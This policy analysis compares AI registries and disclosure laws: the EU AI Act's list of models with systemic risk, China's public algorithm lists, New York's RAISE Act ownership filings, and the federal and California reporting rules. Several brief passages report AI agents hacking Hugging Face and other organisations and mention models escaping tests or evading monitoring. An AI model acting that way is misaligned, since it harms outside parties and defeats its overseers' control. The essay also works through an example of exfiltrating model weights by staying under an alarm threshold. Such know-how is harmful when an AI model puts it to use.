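| Training data | Number of tokens and type, such as text or genetic data |
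| Architecture | A general description, too vague to copy the model from |
| Hardware | Total computing speed, and the cloud company if there is one |
| Security | Measures that protect weights, data and code |
| Tests | Methods and results of any tests the developer ran |
| Monitoring | What the developer tracks after release, and what triggers a response |

Developers would not have to name the sources of their training data, which they guard closely and which might expose them to lawsuits. They would not have to run any particular test either, because McKernon and colleagues considered the science of testing too immature. They would update their entries twice a year.

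McKernon and colleagues propose registering models just before public release. They considered requiring registration earlier, as American regulators do for drugs before clinical trials, and acknowledged that a model could escape control or leak during testing. They chose the later date because early figures would be unreliable and early filing would need a much larger government staff.

### What the public could check

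Only approved officials could read these fields. Anyone else could look up a model by name to see whether its developer had registered it. Developers could also display a certificate or logo to show that a model was registered, much like the padlock that web browsers show for secure websites.

Suppose a hospital wants to buy Larkfield's model. It finds the model in the registry and signs the contract without knowing whether Larkfield tested the model, what the tests found or whether an official has read the entry. McKernon and colleagues warn that weak safety tests can make the public believe a model is safe, and a registration logo could easily have the same effect.

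The hospital learns even less from a negative answer. The developer may have broken the law, or its model may fall below every threshold and need no entry, and the hospital cannot tell which because the compute figure is secret. McKernon and colleagues expect developers to settle this by giving large customers a contractual guarantee, but then the customer depends on the developer's word, which the registry was supposed to make unnecessary. Publishing the compute figure would remove the problem, as would a public note that officials had checked the model and found it exempt.

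### Four hazards in the 2024 proposal

McKernon and colleagues give four kinds of information that could be hazardous to publish, and they are not equally convincing.

The location of hardware and the identities of people with access to a model could help saboteurs and thieves. This is the strongest argument for secrecy, but the proposed registry would collect neither. McKernon and colleagues decided against asking for detailed hardware information, partly because of this risk. The risk is a good reason to leave such fields out, but it does not justify hiding the compute figure or the test results. The closest fields they do request are the emergency contact, which should stay private, and the name of the cloud company, which developers often announce themselves.

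They also list a model's structure, including its training algorithms, size, compute and amount of data. The algorithms are the valuable part, since a rival could copy them. But the architecture field is supposed to be too general for a rival to copy the algorithms from it, so publishing it should reveal little.

The plain figures are harder to judge because they can reveal each other. For many models, a common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations for each parameter and each token:

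compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Larkfield trained its model with 3 × 10^26 operations. If its entry also lists 10^14 tokens of data, a rival can divide the operations by six times the number of tokens and find that the model has about 500 billion parameters. The estimate ignores later rounds of training and counts only the parameters in use. Even so, the rival learns how Larkfield divided its computing budget between a larger model and more data, a choice that developers spend a lot of money to get right. The registry could publish the compute figure, which determines whether a law applies, and keep the token and parameter counts private.

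A single compute figure would add little to what competitors can already estimate. Epoch AI's estimates from test scores are off by a factor of about two, which is accurate enough for a rival that wants to know roughly how far ahead Larkfield is. The exact number is much more useful to a regulator or researcher who needs to know whether a model is above a threshold.

The third item is test results, which McKernon and colleagues fear could show people how to misuse a model or get around its safeguards. A report that reproduces a successful method could do that, but one that gives only a score is much less likely to. A working trick for bypassing Larkfield's safeguards is like an unfixed software flaw that only Larkfield can fix, so in Swire's comparison of attackers and defenders, early publication would mostly help attackers. Once Larkfield has fixed it, customers and other developers can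 learn from the description. Developers already publish many test scores to advertise their models, so the public loses most from secrecy about tests that went badly or were never run.

The last item is the danger that shared data would make developers race each other and neglect safety. This worry concerns competitors rather than attackers. Developers would also add a model to the proposed registry only when it is about to go on sale, and rivals can then try it themselves. Secrecy might even encourage a race if each company overestimates what the others have.

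### What a thief could use

The proposal's hazard list omits security measures and monitoring thresholds, two of the proposal's own registry fields that would be among the most useful to someone trying to steal or misuse a model.

Larkfield's 500 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, make a one-terabyte file. A thief inside the network could copy it out in less than three hours at 100 megabytes a second, but would have to avoid being noticed. Suppose Larkfield's systems raise an alarm when more than 50 gigabytes leave its protected servers in a day. A thief who does not know the limit will probably set off the alarm, but one who has read it in a registry can take 40 gigabytes a day and have the whole file after 25 days. Publishing the thresholds used to monitor a model after release carries a similar risk, because someone who wants help with an attack could keep each request below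 the level that triggers a response.

A general security rating is less dangerous to publish. McKernon and colleagues recommend that regulators adopt a common framework, such as RAND's security levels for model weights. RAND's scale runs from level 1, at which a developer can stop amateurs, to level 5, at which it can withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states. If a company's published rating stayed at level 3 while its models grew more powerful, customers and lawmakers could see that its security had fallen behind. Published ratings would also show thieves which developer had the weakest security. Officials could reduce this danger by giving a company time to improve before publishing its rating.

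Names of people with access would help a thief choose whom to bribe, threaten or deceive with a false email. Thieves can find some of these people on professional networking sites, but a complete official list would save them from guessing who has access.

An intruder who wants to steal a disk, or a spy trying to get a job at the site, needs to know which building holds a model's weights. A hacker attacks over a network and may never need the address, but can use the cloud company's name to learn whose systems to study. The developer also has to load the weights onto servers wherever it runs the model, so a popular model probably exists in many places, and one published address would not reveal them all.

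The company name, model name, release date, licence and compute fields would hardly help a thief, who can learn from advertising and news reports which models are worth stealing.

Two early leaks happened without any registry. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its model LLaMA, and about a week later someone posted them online. In January 2024 a model by the French developer Mistral appeared online, and its chief executive said that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it. In both cases people the developer had trusted with the weights, or someone close to them, passed them on. These leaks are little evidence of what a foreign intelligence service could do with a published security plan, but they suggest that controlling who has access to the weights needs as much attention as physical security.

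Government-only access does not remove the risk either, because a registry with the security plans of every frontier developer would itself be a valuable target for attackers. McKernon and colleagues note that hackers based in China took 22.1 million records from the US government's personnel office in a breach discovered in 2015. Officials could avoid holding the plans by reading them at the developer's offices and filing only a rating. This would protect the details better than a confidential registry field, but it would need inspectors skilled enough to judge the plans.

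### Whether a closed registry is easier to pass

McKernon and colleagues also favor secrecy because they think governments could create a private registry faster. They expect it to face less public scrutiny, raise fewer legal questions about protected information and meet less resistance from developers.

The 2022 EU ruling on registries of company owners showed that a court can strike down public access to a registry after governments have built it. But that case concerned personal data, and most fields in a model registry describe a product. A government could avoid much of this legal risk by leaving people's names out of the public part.

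Companies also resist disclosure, though how much depends on the registry field. A developer has strong reasons to oppose publishing its training methods but little reason to oppose publishing a model's name. Keeping the whole registry confidential to win companies' consent withholds harmless information along with the sensitive.

Less scrutiny may help a registry through its first vote, but it also leaves few outsiders who would miss the registry later. That probably made the closed American ownership registry easier to abandon. A president also cancelled the 2023 executive order under which AI developers reported large training runs to the government in confidence. Politics could have ended both even if they had been public, so they are limited evidence against secrecy. McKernon and colleagues say that registries should be confidential "initially", but they set no date or condition for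 opening them. Companies that had filed under a promise of secrecy would have a fair complaint if their filings were later made public.

### The EU's list of models with systemic risk

The EU has gone further than either proposal, at least in law, because the AI Act requires a public list of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Under the recital that explains the term, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, a model has systemic risk if its wide reach, or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, rights or society, could have a significant effect across the EU market.

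Models usually enter this class when their training compute passes 10^25 operations. The developer's notice to the European Commission must include enough information to prove that the model has reached the threshold. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission rejects weak arguments. The Commission can also classify a model on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The developer can ask for a review six months later if it has new reasons.

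Article 52(6), as amended in July 2026, requires the Commission to publish the list and keep it up to date, with exceptions to protect intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets. The paragraph does not mention security, although the Act's general confidentiality rules also protect public and national security. It also does not specify what information the list must include, so a page of model names with nothing about compute or tests would seem to satisfy it.

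The commercial exception should matter little for a model on sale, since its name is already public. It could matter for an unreleased model, because developers have to notify the Commission when they learn that a model will pass the threshold. That may be months before launch, and an early listing would reveal the product to rivals. The Commission could wait until release to add the name, but then the public list would always lag behind what officials know.

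The article sets no deadline for the first list, and it is unclear whether the Commission has published one. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission's explanation of what changed on 2 August 2026, covers the duty to notify, the talks with developers and the new fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, but does not mention the list.

Officials must already know of at least some models that belong on the EU's list of models with systemic risk. The Commission's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers. He writes that developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their extra duties. The office could not have sent those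 questions without deciding who those developers were. If the list were published, outsiders could check whether the office had missed a developer that should have received them.

Such mistakes are plausible because the AI Office has a small staff. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that the office has 145 employees, of whom 34 work on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has asked for 38 more employees. If the list were published, researchers who estimate training compute could compare it with their own figures and point out omissions without using the office's resources.

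Attackers would gain almost nothing from a registry naming the largest developers, because those companies are already publicly known. Soares lists several that signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. She adds that X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and that Meta did not sign.

The European Commission has also opened a tool for complaints and another for whistleblowers who work with AI developers, according to its page *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Whistleblowers may report facts that no public list would contain. But a researcher without inside knowledge has to guess what a developer told the Commission before she can say that it was wrong.

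The list may also miss models whose danger does not come from scale. ESM3, a protein model, took about 10^24 operations to train, a tenth of the EU threshold. Its status is also unclear because the Commission's guidelines tie general-purpose models to language. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could read the law more broadly, classify ESM3 as a model with systemic risk and publish the decision. The 2024 proposal would have covered ESM3 through its lower threshold for biological data.

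Registries can also miss models that are still in testing. In July 2026 an agent running on two OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as Soares reports. By October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The article also raised the question of whether the AI Act covers models that escape from a test. A registry that starts at public release, as McKernon and colleagues proposed, would have no entry for a model still being tested. The EU's duty to notify can start earlier, so officials might at least know that the model exists.

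### The EU's database of high-risk systems

The AI Act's other registry is a planned database of high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applicants or grade exams. It will record who is responsible for each system and the system's purpose. McKernon and colleagues describe it as mainly a contact directory.

Only the Commission and certain national authorities can read the closed section of the EU database, which covers police, migration, asylum and border systems. Suppliers of systems that help to run critical infrastructure, such as electricity, water and road traffic, register them with national authorities instead of in the EU database.

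The secrecy is easy to defend for infrastructure. A saboteur who learned which program controls a city's water supply, and who made it, would know which software to search for flaws, while few members of the public would have any good use for that information. Secrecy would be harder to defend for a field that gave only the number of such systems in a country, since an attacker would learn nothing from it about any one system.

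Police systems are a harder case because a suspect who knows exactly how a detection tool works may learn to avoid it. But the closed entries omit the system's operating logic and the description of its data, so even the officials who can read them learn less about these systems than about an ordinary recruitment tool. The remaining fields include the supplier's name and the system's purpose. Publishing that a police force uses a certain company's face recognition would hardly help a suspect evade it, and would let a lawyer ask whether the tool had misidentified her client.

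City governments have shown that a registry can describe the algorithms governments use by purpose. McKernon and colleagues mention registries in New York City, Amsterdam and Helsinki. New York City's entries listed each tool's name, agency, purpose and date of first use, and later whether it stored identifying information, none of which explains how to defeat the tool.

The EU database has no track record to assess yet. The July 2026 amendments postponed the duties for some high-risk systems to December 2027 and for others to August 2028.

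### China's public lists

China has run public AI lists for longer. Since 2022, its rules on recommendation algorithms have required companies to file algorithms that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Later rules extended the duty to services that generate text, images and other content. McKernon and colleagues describe the purpose as managing AI's effect on public opinion and preventing social disruption, so the Chinese registry serves the state's control of information at least as much as safety.

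The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, runs the system. Within ten working days of launching a service, a company files its name, the field in which it uses the algorithm and an assessment of the algorithm's risks. The regulator's first public list, in August 2022, covered 30 algorithms from companies such as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Public entries include the company, the algorithm's name and type, the product that uses it, its main purpose and a filing number. The regulator does not publish the company's risk assessment.

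Companies that offer generative AI to the public go through a stricter process. They must assess the service's security before launch, and the regulator's provincial offices examine the result. The technical standard calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and a check on whether the service refuses forbidden ones. The published list is shorter than the one for algorithms and gives the province, the model's name, the company and the date of filing. By the end of 2024 it included 302 services.

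| | Published | Held by the regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and similar algorithms | Company, algorithm, product, purpose, filing number | Risk assessment |
| Generative AI services | Province, model, company, filing date | Security assessment and test materials |

A customer in China can do what the hospital in the earlier example could do. Companies must display an algorithm's filing number in their app or on their website, and an app built on another company's generative model must name the model and its number. Anyone can also browse the lists, which the single-name search in the 2024 proposal would not allow. A researcher abroad can count how many services each province has approved or notice a previously unknown company.

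The Chinese lists contain almost no information about risk. They omit a model's compute, its test results and the reasons officials rejected an application. Readers can see that the regulator accepted a service, but not whether the regulator cared more about political speech or about dangerous abilities such as help with hacking.

China's published lists show that a government can name hundreds of AI services and their makers without publishing anything that would help a thief find the weights. They are weaker evidence that it is safe to publish fields such as security ratings, which China keeps closed, and they do not prove that foreign intelligence services have never used them to choose targets. But the companies advertise the same products to millions of users, so the names add very little to what an attacker already knows.

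## New York's list of frontier developers and their owners

China's public lists name the companies behind AI services but not the people who own them. From 1 January 2027, section 1428 of New York's General Business Law, part of the RAISE Act, will require the largest AI developers to tell a state office who owns them. The office must publish a list of the developers that have filed, but the section's wording doesn't make clear whether the public will see the owners' names.

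The office, called DIGIT (Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust), is part of the Department of Financial Services, which regulates the state's banks and insurers. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reported in September that Marc Gilman, a former head of compliance at an AI security company, would oversee the law's rollout. DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November, and developers have until 1 January to register, according to *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (EconoTimes, 2026).

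### Who has to file

The duty falls on "large frontier developers", which New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines by training compute and revenue. The company must have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or have started a training run that it intends to exceed that number. Its gross revenues in the previous calendar year must also have exceeded $500 million, counting those of any company that controls it, that it controls, or that has the same controlling owner.

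Larkfield, which used 3 × 10^26 operations to train its model, has to file if it earned $2 billion last year. A rival that used investors' money to train a model with as many operations, but earned $100 million, does not have to file unless a big company controls it. The list will therefore miss some well-funded newcomers whose models may be just as dangerous.

Businesses that only use, host or build on someone else's model do not count as frontier developers, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine explains in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The act also exempts accredited universities in the state when they do academic research. It covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, but it can apply to developers based elsewhere that offer their models there.

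New York bars a large developer from developing a frontier model in the state without a current statement on file. The developer may therefore have to file before the model exists, which is earlier than McKernon and colleagues proposed for their registry.

### What the statement contains

New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), the text of section 1428, lists these fields.

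| Field | What the developer files | On the published list? |
|---|---|---|
| Names | Its identity and every name it does business under | Yes, at least the developer's name |
| Addresses | Its main place of business and each office in New York | Unclear |
| Current owners | Private company: everyone with 5% or more. Listed company: anyone with 50% or more | Unclear |
| Past owners | Private company: anyone who held 5% or more in the previous five years | Unclear |
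| Contacts | Names and contact information for three people who answer officials' questions | No |

These fields would not help a thief find the weights, because data centres are not normally offices. The statement also leaves out compute, security measures and test results, although DIGIT can add fields to the form.

The 5% threshold covers far more owners than Britain's, so the four siblings missing from the British registry would all appear on New York's list. The five-year rule also covers an investor who sells just before the developer files.

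The act does not define "beneficially own", and it allows a developer to list "persons or entities". If the minister's company A were an AI developer, it could arguably name only company B, and the reporter would not learn who owns company B. Section 1428 also does not require developers to give the size of each stake, so a 5% owner and a 90% owner would look the same unless the form includes it.

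Few large listed companies have a 50% owner, so most would have no owner to name. The public loses little, because federal securities rules already require most investors who own more than 5% of a listed company to identify themselves in public filings.

Some developers are private subsidiaries of listed companies and seem to fall under both the 5% and 50% rules. If a listed parent owns all of a developer and an investment fund owns 7% of the parent, the fund arguably has to appear under the 5% rule, but only the parent appears under the 50% rule. The section does not settle which rule applies.

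### Renewal and penalties

A developer must renew its statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes owners or the information in the statement changes materially. A new investor acquiring 10% of Larkfield would probably count as a material change. Unlike the EU's new rules, section 1428 sets no deadline in days for reporting a material change.

After notice and a hearing, DIGIT can fine a developer $1,000 for each day that it fails to file or to correct false information. A full year of fines would come to $365,000, or 0.07% of a $500 million annual revenue.

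Developers must also share DIGIT's running costs. If ten developers split a hypothetical $10 million budget equally, each would pay $1 million a year. Staying off the list would cost less than that if the daily fine were the only penalty, but the act also lets DIGIT collect the unpaid share.

The attorney general may be able to seek much larger penalties. She can sue for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one when a large developer fails to "publish or transmit" a required document. The law firm Wiley counts the disclosure statement among those documents in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). That reading is plausible because section 1428 describes its fines as additional to any others in the act. But the section requires developers to "file" the statement, so a developer could argue that the larger penalties concern other documents.

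On 17 November 2026, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the act. Private citizens cannot sue under it, so a former employee who knows that Larkfield left out an owner can only tell officials and hope they act.

### Whether the public will see the owners

DIGIT must publish "a list of large frontier developers who have filed disclosure statements", without the contact information. The simplest interpretation is a list of company names. A newspaper that wanted the list to include owners would argue that lawmakers had no reason to exclude contact information unless they expected other parts of the statement to appear, since a list of company names would not have included it anyway.

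The newspaper could also cite the legislature's finding that developers' disclosures are necessary to inform "the government and the public", but that finding follows a complaint about companies' uneven safety reporting and has little to do with shareholders. Lawmakers also often write exclusions out of caution.

DIGIT probably does not have to publish more than the companies' names. It can probably publish the owners' names as well, because section 1428 keeps only the contact information off the list, and section 1429 lets the office consider further publication requirements if it decides that they would help safety and transparency. A formal rule would give that decision a firmer legal basis.

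Lawyers have not settled whether the public list will include owners. Davis Wright Tremaine and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* both describe a public list without contact information and take no position on owners. It is also unclear which view the Department of Financial Services will take.

Even if DIGIT publishes only company names, a reporter could request a developer's disclosure statement under New York's Freedom of Information Law, which opens state records to anyone unless an exception applies. Lawmakers exempted two kinds of RAISE Act filing from that law: reports of safety incidents, and assessments of the risks from a developer's internal use of its models. They did not exempt disclosure statements. Section 1428 also doesn't let developers redact these statements, though they may redact the safety documents they publish.

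Developers would have to rely on the general exceptions, which let agencies withhold records if disclosure would be an unwarranted invasion of privacy, seriously harm a company's competitive position or endanger someone's life or safety. Agencies could probably withhold contact details. An investment fund's name would be hard to withhold on privacy or safety grounds, though a developer might argue that its list of investors is commercially sensitive.

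Getting the list by request would probably be slow, as it was for Tennessee's handgun permit records before a Memphis newspaper put them online. But a reporter who got the names could publish them, which would end the delay for everyone.

### Threats to people at AI companies

Some attackers choose people because of the companies they run or work for. In December 2024 a gunman killed Brian Thompson, chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, outside a Manhattan hotel where the company was holding an investor conference. In November 2025, WIRED reported that OpenAI had told its San Francisco staff to stay inside their offices because of a threat from someone previously linked to an activist group. Iran's 2026 threat against 18 companies also extended to their employees.

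None of these cases shows that a list of shareholders helps attackers. Chief executives are public figures, and attackers can find a company's staff at its offices. Thompson's killer needed to know when and where to find him, which an ownership registry does not record. Kidnappers seeking ransom, like the gangs in France, are more likely to use such a list, because it could identify rich people who have no public role.

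New York's 5% threshold for listing owners means the list would reveal information about their wealth. If investors value Larkfield at $20 billion, a 5% stake is worth $1 billion, so each individual listed as a current owner would be a billionaire on paper.

### One developer and four owners

Suppose Larkfield is private and its founder owns 30%. A venture capital fund owns 12%, and an investment company belonging to a foreign government owns 8%. Employees and small investors hold the rest, each with less than 5%. A co-founder sold her 6% stake for $300 million two years ago, when the company was worth $5 billion. Larkfield has to name the founder, the fund, the investment company and the co-founder.

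The founder runs the company and gives interviews, so people already know who he is and can guess that he is rich. Publishing his name would put him in little more danger. It would also tell the public little unless DIGIT asked for and published the size of his stake. Customers might then learn whether he can overrule shareholders who want to delay a risky model, although voting rights can differ from ownership.

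Publishing the fund's name would expose conflicts of interest. A reporter might find that the fund also owns part of the firm that tests Larkfield's models for safety, or that a state legislator has money in the fund. The fund is an organisation with an office, so publishing its name would put hardly anyone at risk.

The person behind the fund is a harder case. An investor who owns half of the fund's 12% stake indirectly owns 6% of Larkfield and may have to be listed as a beneficial owner. If he is not well known, publishing his name would reveal to kidnappers a fortune they could not easily have discovered.

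The public would gain most from learning the foreign government's name. Customers could ask whether that government can influence the developer or see its technology, and members of Congress could ask whether federal officials had examined the investment. Outsiders may have no other way to learn of the stake, because the federal committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks works largely in confidence. Disclosure would expose no individual, and the company might lose contracts only because its customers had learned something relevant. A holding company with an uninformative name could still conceal the government's identity, so the gain depends on how DIGIT interprets "beneficially own".

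The co-founder has the strongest case for privacy because she no longer influences Larkfield, may have no security guards and still has the money from her stake. Her name would matter to the public if the stake had gone to someone trying to avoid notice, but the list of current owners should show any buyer with 5% or more. Officials could keep her name for investigations without publishing it, and the public would lose little.

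DIGIT could publish the names of organisations that own developers and treat individuals separately. If it also published individuals' names, it would need a procedure to protect people in danger, as Britain and the EU have, because section 1428 does not include one. The EU court would probably consider publishing individual owners' names openly a serious intrusion on privacy, though its rulings do not bind New York.

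### Criticism and replies

Most criticism concerns the RAISE Act, or state AI laws in general. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version in December 2025, she complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". She had negotiated amendments with lawmakers, and signed them on 27 March 2026. The amendments replaced a compute-based definition of a large developer with the revenue test and cut the attorney general's maximum penalties by 90%.

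John Eden, a lawyer, argued in *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) that New Yorkers might use a Chinese model whose developer has no presence in the United States, and that the attorney general would then have no practical way to obtain records or collect penalties. The amendments did not remove this objection. Eden named Alibaba Cloud, ByteDance and Baidu as companies the law could in theory cover.

Publishing the list helps somewhat, because customers could notice that a well-known developer was missing and ask why. But like the hospital that could not find Larkfield's model in a registry, they could not tell whether the developer had broken the law or was exempt.

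The White House objects to state regulation itself. An official told Spangler that "a patchwork of conflicting state laws" would hold back American innovation. Hochul's spokesperson replied that the governor would use every tool she had to keep New Yorkers safe, but did not address the cost of following many different laws.

That burden is still small for section 1428. California has no equivalent filing, as Morrison Foerster notes, so New York's ownership statement cannot conflict with one there, and a company that already knows its main shareholders can complete it quickly. The objection would be stronger if twenty states required ownership lists with different thresholds.

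Regulators could reduce the duplication by sharing one filing. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange confidential safety reports over an existing platform for financial regulation. States could perhaps share ownership statements the same way.

The federal government may try to block the law instead. President Trump's December 2025 order created a task force to challenge state AI laws, and Davis Wright Tremaine considers New York's a prime target. If a court struck down the safety-reporting duties, the ownership filing could survive, because under the act the rest stands when a court invalidates one part.

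## Reports on training runs and the use of compute

New York's ownership statement lists who owns a developer but not how the developer uses its computing power. The federal government collected some of that information confidentially for about a year. California has since required developers to publish safety documents, and researchers now propose that companies regularly publish figures on how they use their chips.

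### The federal reports of 2023

Under President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023, a company had to report to the Commerce Department if it was training, or planned to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. The threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data was 10^23. Owners of large computing clusters had to report too. A cluster counted if its machines stood in one data centre, had network links faster than 100 gigabits a second and could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second. A cluster of that capacity needs about 100,000 H100 chips and would take eleven and a half days at full speed to reach 10^26 operations.

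Developers had to describe the training, their defences, who held the weights, and the results of tests in which people tried to make the model do something dangerous. Cluster owners had to give the location of each cluster and its total computing power.

The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry for national defence. Officials must keep that information confidential unless the president decides that withholding it would harm the national defence, and anyone who deliberately leaks it faces up to a year in prison. Because Biden used this law, the same confidentiality rule covered a model's compute figure and the location of a cluster.

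In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a detailed rule that would have required companies to report each quarter on training runs planned for the next six months. Suppose Larkfield decided in May to start a large run in August. It would have had to tell the bureau by 15 July, and then answer the bureau's questions within 30 days. The proposal also raised the network speed in the definition of a cluster to 300 gigabits a second. The bureau estimated that no more than 15 companies crossed the thresholds. That estimate is one of the few things outsiders learned about the scheme, and it became public only because agencies have to explain the rules they propose.

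President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, within days of returning to office, and the bureau never finished its rule.

These reports let officials ask about a model's defences before it existed and warn a developer privately about a threat, which outsiders could not have done. But the bureau relied on companies to report themselves. If it had published developers' names and compute figures, researchers could have looked for omissions, as they could with the EU's list. Officials could have kept the locations and security measures confidential, since publishing them would have added almost nothing to that check.

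### The voluntary review of 2026

The Trump administration returned to the subject in 2026 with a voluntary scheme. An order on 2 June gave officials 60 days to write a classified procedure for testing how well models can hack and a framework for early access. Under the framework, developers would give the government and chosen "trusted partners" up to 30 days with a model before its release. The order gave the government no power to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

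*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that officials met the deadline. But the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The White House had no plans to publish the framework and reportedly exempted American models whose weights are public (Hess, 2026, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*).

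Only companies that attended a White House meeting on 4 August received the details. 高 (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, adds that the scheme covers models whose hacking ability reaches a certain threshold, which is also secret.

There are good reasons to keep the tests themselves secret. Developers could train their models on published questions, which would make the scores meaningless, and a list of realistic hacking tasks might help hackers. These reasons don't apply to the rules, such as who may use a model early, how long a review lasts and what happens after a bad result, and an attacker could do little with those.

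Secret rules help the companies that have read them. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that mainly large firms had seen the framework, that developers of open models were largely left out, and that a coalition from the left and the right wanted it published. A small developer can't prepare for a review if it doesn't know whether its model qualifies.

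Outsiders could also use the rules to check whether officials treat companies alike, since officials have little reason to publicise this themselves. In June the Commerce Department issued an export-control order that forced Anthropic to take two models offline, according to 高. Five Democratic senators later asked the White House how it evaluates models and questioned the basis for the restriction. An analyst at Georgetown University told Yicai that a company could not really refuse to cooperate once the White House saw a national security risk in its model. If that is right, the word "voluntary" understates the government's power, and the case for publishing the rules is stronger.

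The framework was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). Later that month, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a separate agreement with the White House on internal controls and independent audits (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). On 3 December, the administration's AI task force and company leaders set deadlines for four of the agreement's goals, though it remains nonbinding (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). Companies are to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, and control standards and board reviews are to follow in January (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, 2026). An auditor may find a problem that the company's own staff missed, but customers will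 benefit directly only if the company publishes at least the auditor's conclusion.

### What California makes developers publish

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers above the 10^26 threshold and adds duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million. Much of it concerns "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack that the model commits without real human oversight, or a model that escapes its developer's or user's control.

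| Document | Who files it | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Framework for managing catastrophic risks | Large developers | The public |
| Report on each new model, with its release date, uses and restrictions | All frontier developers | The public |
| Summary of risk assessments, their results and the role of outside testers | Large developers, in the same report | The public |
| Summary of risks from the developer's own use of its models | Large developers, normally every three months | Office of Emergency Services only |
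| Critical safety incidents | All frontier developers, within 15 days | Office of Emergency Services, which may pass reports to other authorities |

The framework has to describe how the developer decides that a model is dangerous, how it responds, and how it protects unreleased weights. Developers must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. The public documents don't have to state how much compute was used to train a model. Readers of a report on a new model can assume that it passed 10^26 operations, but can't tell by how much.

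When developers describe the defences around unreleased weights, they can redact whatever they must to protect their trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. Larkfield could publish that its systems raise an alarm when too much data leaves the protected servers, but redact the 50-gigabyte limit, which would help a thief avoid triggering it. It would have to say that it had removed a security setting and explain why, as far as it could without defeating the purpose of the redaction, and keep the full text for five years.

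Developers can redact reports without advance approval. A developer could black out an embarrassing test result and call it a trade secret, and readers would see only a gap and an explanation. But the attorney general could later compare the explanation with the hidden text. Careful readers would help her decide which redactions to check, for example by pointing out that one developer redacted a result that all its rivals publish.

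Outsiders can also compare a developer's promises with its conduct. If Larkfield promises in its framework that independent testers will examine every model, but its report on a new model mentions none, a reporter can ask why. The attorney general, who alone can sue, might also take an interest, because a large developer can face a penalty of up to $1 million for breaking its own framework. Lawmakers cut the maximum from $10 million, according to an analysis by a California Assembly committee.

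### What stays closed in California

The public cannot use California's records law to request incident reports, summaries of internal risks or warnings from employees. The Legislature explained in the act that publishing such reports could endanger people or make it harder to deal with an incident. This reasoning is persuasive during an incident, because a report that a model has found a way around its developer's monitoring could teach other people to do the same until the developer fixes the weakness.

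The reason is weaker for old incidents and for the quarterly summaries. An earlier version of the bill would have required developers to publish assessments of risks from internal use, according to the same committee analysis. These assessments matter because a developer may use its strongest models internally for months before anyone else can use them. The state could publish parts of the assessments after a delay, but the act doesn't provide for this.

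From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will send lawmakers and the governor a yearly report on incidents that leaves out the developers' names. If it covers only one or two incidents, it will have to be vague to keep the developers anonymous, and readers will learn little.

The office may also receive few reports. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by an agent running on OpenAI models. This is probably because of how the law defines a critical safety incident. The definition covers loss of control or access to a model's weights only if somebody dies or is injured, other harm only if a catastrophic risk has materialised, and deception only if a model uses it against its own developer's controls in a way that raises catastrophic risk. A break-in at another company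 can be serious without meeting any of these conditions. The public still learned about the attack, so secrecy was not the problem in this case.

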